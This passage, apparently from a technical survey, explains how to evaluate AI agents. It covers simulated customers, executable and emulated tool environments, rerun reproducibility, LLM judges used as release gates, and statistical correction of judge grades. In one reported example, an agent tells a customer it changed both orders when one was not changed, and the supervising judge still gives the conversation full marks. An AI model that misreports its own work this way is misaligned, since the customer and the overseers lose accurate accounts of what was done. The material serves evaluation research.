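| Customer | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Personas from a simple prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 |
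| Program before the search | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Program after the search | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Real people | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Default customers wrote about 55 words per message, compared with 11 for the evolved ones and 9 for people. On the four behavioural parts of the User-Sim Index, the retail score rose from 35.1 to 76.5, with people at 87.8. The search reached similar scores when the researchers started it with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers instead of difficult ones, so it was not just returning the traits they had put in.

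Optimising against a classifier can produce text that passes as human only on that classifier, so Chopra and colleagues also had people judge the conversations. Sixteen annotators read 87 conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged 80.4% of the evolved customers to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of default simulators. This is strong evidence that the evolved customers write like people, but it doesn't show that a customer labelled "withholds information" behaves like real people who withhold information, or that only this trait has changed.

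The published sample personas give reason for doubt. In one task, Yusuf Hernandez wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip. In one version he is a retired teacher, with instructions to "forget" the half zip and mistype his email address. If the simulator follows these instructions and never corrects the errors, the agent may be unable to complete the exchange, however well it handles irritable customers. In another version Yusuf is a legal clerk with the withholding trait switched off, but his instructions still include withholding his email address. Comparing these two personas would not isolate the effect of withholding, because both customers withhold information.

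### How agent success changes

Difficult customers can greatly lower an agent's score. Chopra and colleagues tested a Gemma-4-31B agent with four simulated customers prompted to be sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused, taken from separate work by He and colleagues. Before any extra training, the agent completed 65% of retail tasks with the default customer and 18% on average with the difficult ones. Some of that 47-point drop may come from customers who never convey a usable request, so it can't all be attributed to how the agent handles impatience or confusion.

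The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on conversations with default customers and another on a mixture that included evolved ones. With the four difficult retail customers, the first copy succeeded 21.3% of the time on average and the second 25.0%. With one conversation per task, that is 34 successes out of 160 for the first copy and 40 for the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Five of the six extra successes were with the confused customer.

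A live study provides more relevant evidence because people replaced the simulated customers. In 239 chats with 36 participants, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks and the other agent 29.5%. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the mixture-trained agent and 18.6% of chats with the other. The success rates differ by 6.9 points with a standard error of about 6, so a simple comparison does not rule out chance. After accounting for which tasks each agent received, Chopra and colleagues report a larger advantage, about twice the odds of success.

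At each turn, the live participants saw cards on the screen suggesting two things they might think or do, one cooperative and one resistant. This brought the chats closer to the benchmark's tasks, but as a result the study does not show how often customers would resist without being prompted.

### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

A simulator should also change its behaviour when the assistant changes, by about as much as people do. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected data to test this for *ConvApparel*. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes and shoes with an AI assistant, producing 4,146 conversations with 14,736 turns in total. They sent about 80% of the tasks to a good assistant and 20% to a bad one, without telling the participants. The bad assistant searched the catalogue with degraded information and was instructed to subtly misread keywords, repeat questions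 and insert irrelevant facts. For example, when one shopper asked for black heels for a wedding, it told a story about brides who wear black shoes.

The share of people reporting frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Acceptance of recommendations fell by 10.8%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One received only a prompt describing how to behave. Another also received, at each turn, the three most similar human conversations from the dataset. They fine-tuned the third (trained it further) on the human conversations. In their main test, which they call counterfactual validation, they gave the second and third simulators data from the good assistant only and then had them talk to the bad one.

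The table shows how far each simulator was from people who used the bad assistant. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they do not overlap.

| Behaviour with the bad assistant | Prompt only | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words written by the user | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
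| Statements of preference | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Accepted recommendations | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rejected recommendations | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The simulator with retrieved examples was closer to people than the prompted one on ten of eleven measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on nine. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in Google's announcement of the *ConvApparel* dataset that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. An evaluator who used it to compare the two assistants would therefore underestimate how much the bad one annoys people.

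In the paper's published figures, the fine-tuned simulator is closer to people than the one given retrieved examples on eight of the eleven measures, although the paper's discussion says retrieved examples generalise better. The same fine-tuned simulator also matched people talking to the bad assistant better than a version fine-tuned on conversations with both assistants. Training on the relevant data should not make a simulator worse, so some of these differences are probably due to variation between training runs.

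Even the better simulators remained distinguishable from people. When the researchers compared two random groups of 300 human conversations with the good assistant, the statistic never exceeded 0.10. A classifier trained to separate human from simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and one that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

The test also covers only one change of assistant, in one kind of shopping. A simulator that matches people who meet the bad assistant does not necessarily react correctly, since it could behave the same way with the good one. The aim is to measure how behavior changes between assistants, so the same simulator must be close to people with both.

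### Traits taken from finished conversations

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, identifies a common way to build the wrong reaction into a simulator. The simulator is trained on conversations labelled after the fact, for example as "frustrated user", but the frustration may have come from the old assistant's unhelpful answers. If an evaluator asks for a frustrated user to test a better assistant, the simulator may produce angry messages whatever the assistant does.

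*Using Simulators to Test LLM Evaluations Under Known Distribution Shift* gives the example of a shopping assistant that used to recommend two items equally often. Customers buy one item 80% of the time when it is recommended and the other 20% of the time, so half of the recorded conversations end in a purchase. A simulator trained with the label "buys" or "does not buy" learns that each label applies to half of users. A new assistant that always recommends the popular item would make a sale 80% of the time with real customers but only 50% of the time in the simulation, because the label determines the outcome before the assistant replies.

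To measure the problem, Tennenholtz and colleagues added more assistant styles to the ConvApparel data, trained simulators on nine of them and tested on four others. With an extremely terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message and expressed negative sentiment in 11.9% of cases. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words and was negative in 26.8%. A simulator that updated the user's mood at each turn, using only the conversation so far, came closer, with 14.1 words and 18.2% negative. When it also received the assistant's instructions during training and testing, it nearly matched people, with 11.8 words and 12.2% negative.

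For a stress test, the researcher can set a trait the simulated user has before the conversation, such as low patience, and a rule for how the user's mood responds to the assistant. The number of users who become angry then depends on how the assistant behaves, so the researcher can measure how well it prevents anger.

### Checks before calling a persona change a known shift

Suppose a researcher wants to turn detailed customers into terse ones. These studies support five checks:

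1. **Define the trait before the conversation.** "Writes fewer than ten words per message" is suitable. "Had a short conversation" is not, because the agent partly determines the length.
2. **Measure whether the trait governs behaviour.** *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) does this by giving a model a full persona and an everyday errand that never mentions the trait under test, then marking whether the model's actions fit it. Perfect obedience is not the goal, though. In the study by Tennenholtz and colleagues, prompted simulators scored 0.90 for matching a psychological profile, while the people whose conversations supplied the profiles scored 0.72.
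3. **Confirm that the task is the same.** *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* includes a persona swap that changes the writing style but keeps the goal and requirements. Another of its alterations removes the requirements and keeps the opening message, after which the simulated user may accept work that the original user would have rejected. Comparing opening messages would miss this, so the researcher should check which facts and requirements the customer conveys by the end.
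4. **Ask control questions in separate copies of the conversation.** The terse and detailed customers should give similar answers about traits that the researcher meant to hold fixed, with every agent under test. Two batches of the same customer show how much difference to expect by chance.
5. **Compare the change with people.** If real terse customers lower an agent's success by ten points and simulated ones lower it by thirty, the dial is wrongly calibrated. At least one agent in this comparison should differ from those in the simulator's training data.

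A persona that fails the fourth check can still expose a weak evaluation protocol, but the researcher cannot attribute the protocol's error to terseness or expect the same error when real customers become terse.

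## Tools and environments that can be rerun and altered

The tools an agent works with can shift as much as its users do. A shop changes its order system, a server times out, or an email arrives while the agent is working. Researchers seldom study such shifts on live services because they can't restore a real shop to an earlier state. Live services also change on their own, which *LiveMCPBench* (2025) gives as the reason most tool benchmarks simulate their tools.

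There are two main ways to simulate a tool. In an executable environment, code computes each response from stored data, while in an emulated environment, a language model writes the response. Emulation takes less work to set up because it needs little more than a description of the tool, and it may be the only option when the original system is gone, as with many recorded coding sessions.

### One cancelled order, two environments

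Suppose an agent cancels order 1042 and then looks it up. In an executable environment, the cancel function finds the order in a database, checks that it hasn't shipped, changes its status to "cancelled", records a refund and returns a confirmation. The look-up function then reads the same record and returns "cancelled". Unless the code has a bug, the two responses agree every time.

In a purely emulated environment, a language model reads the agent's call and writes a confirmation, but no database records the change. When the agent looks up the order, the model has to infer the status from the transcript. It may write "processing", which is a plausible status for an order, or give a different refund amount from the one in its first response.

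This kind of emulator error can reverse a comparison between agents. An agent that checks its work finds the contradiction and may tell the customer that the cancellation failed, while one that never checks gives the right answer and looks better.

### A simulated phone with its own clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an executable environment built at Meta. The benchmark has 800 scenarios written by people, plus 320 altered versions, and runs on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE). The agent works on a simulated phone with twelve apps, such as email, calendar, shopping and cabs, which offer 101 tools in total. Each app stores its own data, which write tools can change and read tools can only look up.

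ARE logs everything that happens as a timestamped event. A researcher can schedule an event for a fixed time, for a set time after another event, or for when a condition is met, such as a ride cancellation that happens only if the agent has booked a ride. In one scenario, the agent messages the user's mother in a chat app to ask for a password, and she replies by email. A notification policy determines which events the agent learns about without looking for them. The environment behaves the same way each time it runs with the same starting state and random seed.

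In ARE, the clock keeps running while the model composes its response. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the platform, contrasts this with VendingBench, where time advances only when the agent acts and new events arrive in a batch each simulated morning. If an agent in ARE chooses to wait, the simulation jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario lasting hours can run in minutes.

Froger et al. measured the effect of the model's thinking time by rerunning the time-sensitive scenarios with thinking taking no simulated time. In one such scenario, the agent must order a cab if colleagues haven't answered within three minutes. The action must come between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due time.

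| Time-sensitive scenarios completed (%) | Clock runs while the model thinks | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.0 | 34.4 |

The two models swap ranks even though the tasks, tools and scoring are the same. GPT-5 would rank first on a benchmark that stops the clock, but that makes it the right choice only for a company that can run its jobs overnight, not for one whose agent has to act within minutes.

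### Adding failures and distractions

Gaia2 also has a noise setting, which makes tools fail at random, changes how the agent has to call them, and adds irrelevant events such as spam. Froger and colleagues varied the probability of tool errors and the frequency of random events on 160 of its scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 31.2% of them with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% with medium noise and 8.1% with high noise.

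The drop at high noise is far too large to be due to chance. All four figures correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 160, which suggests that each scenario was run once at each noise level. The difference between two levels then has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain at low noise is probably due to chance, and the drop at medium noise could be partly due to chance too.

The noise setting also makes tool failures and distracting messages more frequent together, so one can't tell from these scores which of them lowered performance. A company with unreliable tools but few distracting messages would need to vary the two separately, which the platform makes easy. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope with much more noise.

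### Checking actions against a reference plan

To grade a run, ARE compares the agent's write actions with a reference plan, the shortest sequence of write actions that completes the task. Human annotators wrote these plans. The verifier works in steps:

1. It checks that the agent used each write tool as many times as the plan does.
2. It takes the planned actions in order and looks for a matching action by the agent. Code compares details that must be exact, such as an order number, and a language model judges flexible text, such as the body of an email.
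3. It accepts a match only if the agent had already completed the steps that this action depends on and, where the plan sets a time, acted within the allowed window.
4. It passes the run if every planned action has a match.

The agent may read any amount of data without penalty, so it can look up order 1042 after cancelling it. An agent that cancels the wrong order and then reinstates it would fail, whereas τ-bench could miss the mistake because it checks the final database. But the verifier can be too strict. If the plan sends a message through the Chats app, an agent that sends the same message through the Messages app fails. Because the plan lists only the necessary changes, researchers can add noise without writing a new plan.

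Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Of the runs it passed, 99% were real successes (a precision of 0.99), and it passed 95% of the real successes (a recall of 0.95). It therefore passed about 4% fewer runs than people did (0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96). A language model that judged the whole run by itself had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83, so it passed about 57% more runs than people did.

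### How well language models emulate tools

An executable environment can also supply the correct answers for testing an emulated one. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) had an agent call tools in 191 small Python environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. For each call, they recorded the tool's response and the stored data before and after. They chose 400 of these calls, from 167 environments, and asked seven language models to predict what the code had done.

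Each model received the data as it was before the tool call, the call itself and the tool's code. It had to write the tool's response and list every change to the data. The researchers applied the listed changes and checked whether the result matched the recorded data exactly. They scored the response separately.

When a call changed nothing, the models got the data right 99% to 100% of the time. When a call changed something, they did so only 10% to 23% of the time. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 steps for each number of changes:

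| Changes to the data | Steps with the new data fully right, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100 |
| 1 | 53–81 |
| 2 | 22–39 |
| 4 | 11–19 |
| 5 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 6–24 |

Cancelling an order could easily involve four or five changes: the status, the cancellation time, the refund, the stock count and perhaps a log entry. Accuracy recovers somewhat at seven changes. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the original 400 steps and traced it to repetitive updates, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar.

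Overall scores on the original set ranged from 32.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 42.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-5.4 at 42.0%. These averages depend heavily on the mix of steps. Qwen3.5 scored about 23% on steps that change the data, which make up three quarters of the set, and about 100% on the rest. If only a fifth of the steps changed the data, the same model would score about 85% overall (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 23). Letting the models reason first barely helped, raising the best overall score to 43.5%.

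Some errors came from rules the models invented. Four models rejected three valid wildlife sightings submitted in one call, and three of the models did so by calling ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid. In another case, the data showed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 responded that it was already completed. This resembles the contradiction over order 1042, except that here the model had been given the correct status.

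Other errors did not show in the response. On steps with five changes in the original set, GLM-5's response matched the recorded one 90% of the time, but its data matched 2% of the time. An agent in such an environment would see a normal confirmation and have no sign of the error until a later call depended on the missing change.

The exact-match rule makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In a login example, Qwen3.5 found all five changes but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off, and no model can know exactly when the code ran. On steps with three or more changes, GPT-5.4 was right 19% of the time, and 28% of its failures involved a timestamp or another value generated during the run. Counting all of those failures as correct would raise its score to about 42%. A simple fix is to let code supply such values.

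In other ways the test is easier than real emulation. Many emulators receive only a tool's documentation, not its code, and must work out the current data from the conversation. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct data at each step, so their scores do not measure how errors accumulate. If an emulator got each change right 70% of the time and never repaired a mistake, its data would be fully correct after five changes about 17% of the time. None of the seven models tested was among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and a newer one might do considerably better.

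### Cached responses

Another approach is to save responses from real tools and reuse them. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) does this for ToolBench, an older benchmark built on thousands of online services. Only 44.4% of test calls to those services still worked when the team checked. The system first looks for a saved response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the live service, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the documentation and up to five real examples. The system saves the new response in either case.

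Reusing saved responses gives repeated calls the same answer, so it suits tools whose answers don't depend on earlier actions. The system finds a saved response by the tool's name and the call's arguments, which don't reflect the current state. If an agent looks up order 1042, cancels it and looks it up again, the second call is identical to the first and would return the old status.

Agents whose earlier runs had helped fill the cache found a saved response for about 97% of their calls, compared with 76% to 91% for newer agents. The newer agents therefore depended more on the live services and the emulator, which could affect comparisons between older and newer agents.

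To test stability, Guo and colleagues disabled up to half of a set of working tools. Scores fell considerably in the original benchmark but hardly changed in the new one, because the emulator replaced the missing tools. This stability is useful for comparing agents over several years, but the score provides little evidence of how an agent copes when a live service goes down, since the benchmark hides such outages.

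Human judges could not reliably tell the emulated responses from real ones, and slightly favoured the emulated ones, but a later experiment shows why this is weak evidence that an emulator can replace real services. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran agents on the same 158 requests with real services, with GPT-4o as the emulator, and with a small model trained on about 95,000 examples of calls and responses. Agents scored significantly lower with GPT-4o than with the real services, but about the same with the trained model. This is good evidence for training an emulator on real responses, but only for working tools, because the researchers removed requests that involved unavailable tools and did not model connection failures.

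### A deliberately difficult emulator

ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tests agents for safety risks by using a language model to emulate their tools. It includes an emulator that deliberately makes conditions difficult, which can put an agent into rare and dangerous situations without anyone having to program them. The researcher can reuse the same starting scenario and instructions with every agent.

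The difficulties are less repeatable because the emulator writes them in response to what the agent does, so one agent may face a harder test than another. As in any stress test, the failure rate is not the risk to expect in real use, with live tools. Someone also needs to check each failure for contradictions like the one over order 1042, which the emulator causes.

### What to save for a rerun

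According to the formula for an interaction, a rerun must keep everything that affects the opening request, the replies, the responses or the score the same.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Starting state: all accounts, orders, files and messages | Order 1042 is still cancelled from the previous run |
| Event schedule: times, triggers and notification rules | An email arrives after the agent has finished |
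| Random seeds for tool failures, simulated users and models | A different tool call fails |
| Prompts for the agent, user, emulator and judge | The simulated customer becomes more forthcoming |
| Code for the tools, agent loop and scoring, with all limits and settings | A longer time limit turns failures into successes |
| Exact version of every model, with its sampling settings | The same prompt produces different replies |

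If the clock runs while the model generates a response, the researcher should also save response times, because a busy server could make the same agent miss a deadline. Froger and colleagues handle outages by pausing the simulation during a response and then moving the clock forward by a matching amount of time.

Two agents can face different failures even when they run with the same saved seed. Suppose the seed makes the third tool call fail. That call may be a harmless look-up for one agent and an order cancellation for another. A researcher can avoid this by tying each failure to a particular tool, for example by making the first attempt to cancel an order fail for every agent.

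### Models that change or disappear

The last row of the table is the hardest to satisfy because many evaluations use models that run on a company's servers. If the company updates the model, one part of the formula changes even though the researcher's files don't. Any difference between the old and new scores could then come from the agent, the simulated user, the emulator or the judge, depending on which used the updated model.

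Guo and colleagues (2024) warned that the model behind their emulator might change even under the same version number. When they tried two versions of the model at two randomness settings, one agent's score ranged from 73.2% to 77.3%. They considered this variation acceptable, but it is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched agents.

Replacing a judge can also change scores. Gaia2's verifier uses Llama 3.3 70B as its judge, and when Froger and colleagues substituted Gemini 2.5 Pro, the verifier's recall fell from 0.95 to 0.89. On runs like the labelled ones, that change alone would lower a score of 42% to about 40%.

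If the company retires the model, nobody can rerun the evaluation, and only the saved transcripts remain. By 2025, Guo and colleagues were already calling the judge models used in ToolBench and StableToolBench "legacy models". Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of a model with downloadable weights. With a hosted model, the best option is to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios while both are available, and measure the difference.

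### Why one run is not enough

Even if everything is saved, a hosted model may give different replies to the same prompt. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* lists three sources of variation between runs: random word choice, differences in how servers process a request, and the environment. A shared seed may control only some of these.

Gaia2 reports two scores for Claude Sonnet 4 at medium noise on the 160-scenario subset: 27.7% in the main results, which average three runs, and 23.8% in the noise experiment. A single pass over 160 scenarios at this success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the two scores are consistent. But an evaluator who saw only one of them could easily misjudge the effect of the noise.

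To estimate the model's average performance, the researcher needs to repeat each scenario with new seeds and record every seed. Replaying a run perfectly would only reproduce the same lucky or unlucky result. Even after ten runs of a scenario that the agent completes half the time, the estimated completion rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

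## Automated judges and error estimates tested against known answers

Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of chance on a score, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the grading or in the formula that turns grades into an estimate. Researchers can also test the judge and the formula on cases with known answers, such as an agent they broke on purpose or a population whose true average is on record, and check how close each comes to the right answer.

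### A release gate made of two language models

Companies often compare two versions of an agent by having one language model play the customers and another, the LLM judge, score the transcripts. They then deploy the version with the higher average score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) calls this procedure a gate and tests whether it ranks agents in the same order as τ²-Bench's check of what each agent did in the database.

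They gave the judge two different sets of instructions:

- **Supervisor:** decide whether the agent is safe to release. The judge reads everything, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and gives a score from 1 to 7 that puts following policy first and completing the task second.
- **Shopper:** say how the conversation felt. The judge reads only the messages a customer would see.

Three people also rated 150 of the transcripts. They saw what the shopper saw and were told to rate the feeling of being served.

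### Agents broken on purpose

For the controlled test, Bodhwani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in twelve configurations with the same prompt and tools. Eight worked normally, with different randomness settings and at most a mild limit on reply length. They impaired the other four, for example by cutting off every reply after 96 tokens (pieces of words) or ending every conversation after six steps. Each configuration had 60 conversations across six customer personalities and two kinds of business, for a total of 720.

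| Configuration | Tasks completed (%) | Supervisor score | Shopper score | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working configurations | 62–68 | 4.07–4.50 | 4.32–4.87 | 3.24–4.67 |
| Replies cut at 96 tokens | 20 | 2.27 | 3.68 | 2.94 |
| Replies cut at 72 tokens, 12 steps | 2 | 2.38 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| Replies cut at 48 tokens, stop at first error | 0 | 1.65 | 3.85 | 2.69 |
| Six steps | 0 | 2.70 | 4.87 | 4.64 |

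The supervisor's scores put all four broken agents below all eight working ones. Satisfaction ratings from both the shopper and the human raters put three of the four at the bottom, missing only the agent with six steps, which was pleasant and clear until the conversation stopped. Satisfaction ratings can therefore detect garbled replies but may miss an agent that never gets to the task. This weakness is more specific than the one Bodhwani and colleagues describe, which is that satisfaction stays nearly flat while success collapses. The human figures are rough, since they come from about a dozen conversations per configuration.

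The eight working configurations were supposed to include three good ones and five medium ones. But the good ones completed 66% of tasks and the medium ones 64%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test therefore shows only whether a judge can tell broken agents from working ones.

Whether a conversation ended normally, which can be checked without a judge, tracked success about as well as the automated judge did. Its correlation with success across the twelve configurations was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the judge, called the supervisor. But the researchers had broken all four agents by cutting something short. In a larger set of ordinary agents, 96.5% of the 1,485 failures ended normally, and the correlation for normal endings fell to 0.51, while the supervisor's was 0.94. An evaluator who had tested both methods only on the broken agents might have chosen the one that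 works less well on ordinary agents.

### Close calls between working agents

The larger set has 3,691 transcripts from 25 agent configurations, which use models from six companies and completed between 28% and 87% of their tasks. The correlation of 0.94 is for Claude Opus 4.8 as the supervisor. With three other judge models, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94.

Much of that agreement arises because the agents' success rates vary widely. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten points, Opus 4.8 ranked the worse one higher in about 1% of pairs. When they differed by less, it ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%). Two good versions of a company's own agent usually differ by less than ten points.

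Some of that 31% may not be due to the judge. Each agent's measured success rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so the measured order of two close agents can be wrong. If the standard error of each difference were 5 points and the measured gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, a judge that ranked agents by their true long-run success rates would still contradict the measured order in about a fifth of close pairs. The actual share is probably lower because the agents worked on the same tasks.

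Some mistakes are too large to explain this way. Opus 4.8 gave an average score of 5.51 to a GPT-5.4 agent that completed 74% of its tasks and 5.00 to a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that completed 87%. The supervisor's instructions put policy before success, so some of GPT-5.4's lead may come from following rules that the database check does not test. A company that cares mainly about completed tasks would still have picked the worse agent using these scores.

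Averaging all four judges did not help. The average also got 27 of the 87 close pairs wrong, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Error fell to 14.8% when the gate left pairs unranked if their scores were too close to tell apart, but the gate then ranked at most half of the close pairs.

Judges may also favour their own company's models. Compared with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on the seven-point scale, which Bodhwani and colleagues call self-preference. But the difference could also arise because GPT-5.5 scores Claude agents too low. The best agent by tasks completed was Claude Opus 4.6, which Opus 4.8 ranked fourth and GPT-5.5 ranked ninth.

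The ranking stayed largely the same when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, with a correlation of 0.93. However, the average success rate of the twelve controlled configurations fell from 32% to 21% in a matched comparison on retail tasks. Nobody has yet run the same test with live customers.

### Satisfied customers whose tasks failed

The human raters were satisfied (at least 5 out of 7) with 40 of the 150 conversations. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), nearly the same rate as in all 150 (57.3%). A rater's satisfaction therefore gave no sign of whether the agent had succeeded, although a sample of 40 is too small to rule out a difference of 15 points.

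In one of these conversations, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, v-neck and polyester. The agent said it had made both changes, and he left satisfied, but one order had not changed. The human raters, who could not see the mistake, gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The supervisor could see all 13 tool calls, including the one that was incorrect, but still gave the conversation 7.

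People can also miss obvious errors. In a maths tutoring conversation from SimulatorArena, the question was how many passes eleven players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player, but then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The student rated the conversation 10 out of 10, while Opus 4.8, as supervisor, rated it 1 out of 7. Of 31 tutoring conversations that people rated 8 or higher, 12 contained wrong answers.

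The supervisor's verdicts on single conversations were more informative than satisfaction, but the size of the advantage depended on the agents. In the larger set, 20% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. In the sample of 150, 48% of those it approved had failed, compared with 57% overall. A threshold chosen on one set of agents may therefore let through many more failures on another.

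Satisfaction scores also depend on who the customers are. Anxious and sceptical simulated customers had the same success rate, 38%, but the shopper's scores for them differed by 1.2 points. If a company's customers became more anxious, its satisfaction score could change even if the agent completed as many tasks as before.

### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

An evaluator can have people grade some of the conversations and use those grades to correct the judge's grades on the rest. Market researchers do much the same when they combine an LLM's predicted survey answers with real respondents' answers. Tigre and Souto compared several formulas for doing this, and an invented example with conversations shows how the formulas work.

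A company has 1,000 conversations, 400 with detailed users and 600 with terse ones. The agent succeeded with 90% of the detailed users and 40% of the terse users, so its true success rate is 0.60. The automated judge correctly scores the conversations with detailed users but marks 60% of those with terse users as successes, so its average is 0.72. People grade 160 conversations with detailed users and only 40 with terse ones. Their average grade is 0.80 because their sample has too many easy cases.

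**Inverse weighting** uses only the human grades. It divides each grade by π, the chance that a conversation of that kind received one:

estimate = sum of (human grade / π) ÷ sum of (1 / π)

Here π is 160/400 = 0.4 for detailed users and 40/600 = 1/15 for terse ones. The estimate is (144/0.4 + 16 × 15)/1,000 = 0.60, which is correct. If the evaluator wrongly assumes that π is the same for every conversation, the estimate goes back to 0.80.

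**Prediction-powered inference (PPI)** starts from the judge's average and adds the judge's average error on the conversations that people graded:

estimate = average judge grade over all conversations + average of (human grade − judge grade) over the graded ones

The judge was 0.20 too high on 40 of the 200 graded conversations, so the correction is −0.04 and the estimate is 0.68. The correction is too small because the judge makes its errors on terse users, who are rare among the graded conversations. PPI assumes that the graded conversations are a representative sample of all conversations.

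A variant called PPI++ chooses how far to rely on the judge, so as to make the uncertainty as small as possible:

estimate = average human grade + λ × (average judge grade over all conversations − average judge grade over the graded ones)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.84) = 0.74, which is worse because it relies more on the unrepresentative human grades.

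**The combined estimator**, known as augmented inverse probability weighting, uses both weights and an outcome model, which predicts the human grade *m* for every conversation:

estimate = average over all conversations of [*m* + (*R* / π) × (human grade − *m*)]

*R* is 1 if people graded the conversation and 0 if they did not. With the judge's grades as *m* and the correct weights, the correction is −0.12 and the estimate is 0.60. The estimate is also 0.60 with equal weights and an outcome model that correctly predicts 40% for terse users. With equal weights and the judge's grades as *m*, the weights and the outcome model are both wrong, and the estimate is 0.68.

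One correct part is enough because the remaining error is a product. For any kind of conversation, it is on average

(1 − true π / assumed π) × (predicted grade − true grade)

For terse users, the error is (1 − (1/15)/0.2) × (0.60 − 0.40), or about 0.13. Since they make up 60% of conversations, the overall estimate is 0.08 too high. If either factor is zero, the error disappears.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

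An estimate usually comes with a 95% interval, and coverage is the share of repeated runs in which that interval contains the true value. Coverage should be about 95%. If it is lower, the intervals miss the true value too often, and if it is higher, they are wider than necessary. Measuring coverage requires a simulation that repeats the survey thousands of times.

Tigre and Souto ran 2,000 repetitions of each setting in the table below. In the covariate-shift setting, the people who responded differed from those invited. In the concept-shift setting, the LLM's predicted answers were also wrong on average. Bias is the average error of the estimate.

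| Method | Bias, covariate shift | Coverage (%) | Bias, concept shift | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM answers alone | 0.00 | 99.75 | 0.18 | 7.20 |
| PPI | 0.00 | 100.00 | −0.11 | 94.30 |
| PPI++ | 0.09 | 72.95 | 0.07 | 85.45 |
| Inverse weighting, wrong weights | 0.27 | 2.90 | 0.22 | 4.25 |
| Combined, both parts right | 0.00 | 95.65 | 0.00 | 95.05 |
| Combined, only weights right | −0.03 | 99.50 | −0.01 | 99.90 |
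| Combined, only outcome model right | 0.00 | 94.15 | 0.00 | 93.45 |
| Combined, both parts wrong | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Under covariate shift, the LLM's answers were already correct on average, so PPI had nothing to correct. Its 100% coverage there does not show that it can handle unrepresentative respondents. PPI++ relied less on the LLM's answers and picked up some of the respondents' bias. Under concept shift, PPI was off by 0.11, but its intervals were so wide that they still covered the truth 94.3% of the time. Because coverage can be near 95% even when the estimate is poor, evaluators should also check the bias.

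The combined estimator had little bias whenever one of its parts was right. Its intervals were less dependable, and their coverage fell as low as 88% in another simulated setting when only the outcome model was right. When both parts were wrong, the estimator was no better than badly weighted human answers.

No method that uses the human answers can correct the bias that arises when people's willingness to respond depends on the answer they would have given. In that setting, the combined estimator was off by 0.23, and its interval contained the true value in at most 0.2% of runs, even with both models specified correctly. The LLM's answers alone happened to be right, but a real evaluator would have had no way to know that.

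Tigre and Souto found the same contrast after hiding some of the human answers in real datasets. In a US political survey, the LLM's average rating of the Democratic Party was 12 points off on a 100-point scale. When they hid answers based only on recorded traits, the combined estimator reduced the error to about 0.01 points, and its intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time. When they hid answers based on the rating itself, the estimate was 5.3 points off and the intervals never contained the true value.

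### What carries over to conversations

These experiments concern survey answers, where each person gives one answer and the question does not change in response. The same arithmetic applies to grades for finished conversations. Evaluators have an advantage over survey researchers because they can choose at random which conversations people will grade. They then know π exactly, and nonresponse can't remove conversations from the sample. A company that uses ratings customers choose to leave has the same problem as survey researchers, since customers with a good or bad experience may be more likely to leave one.

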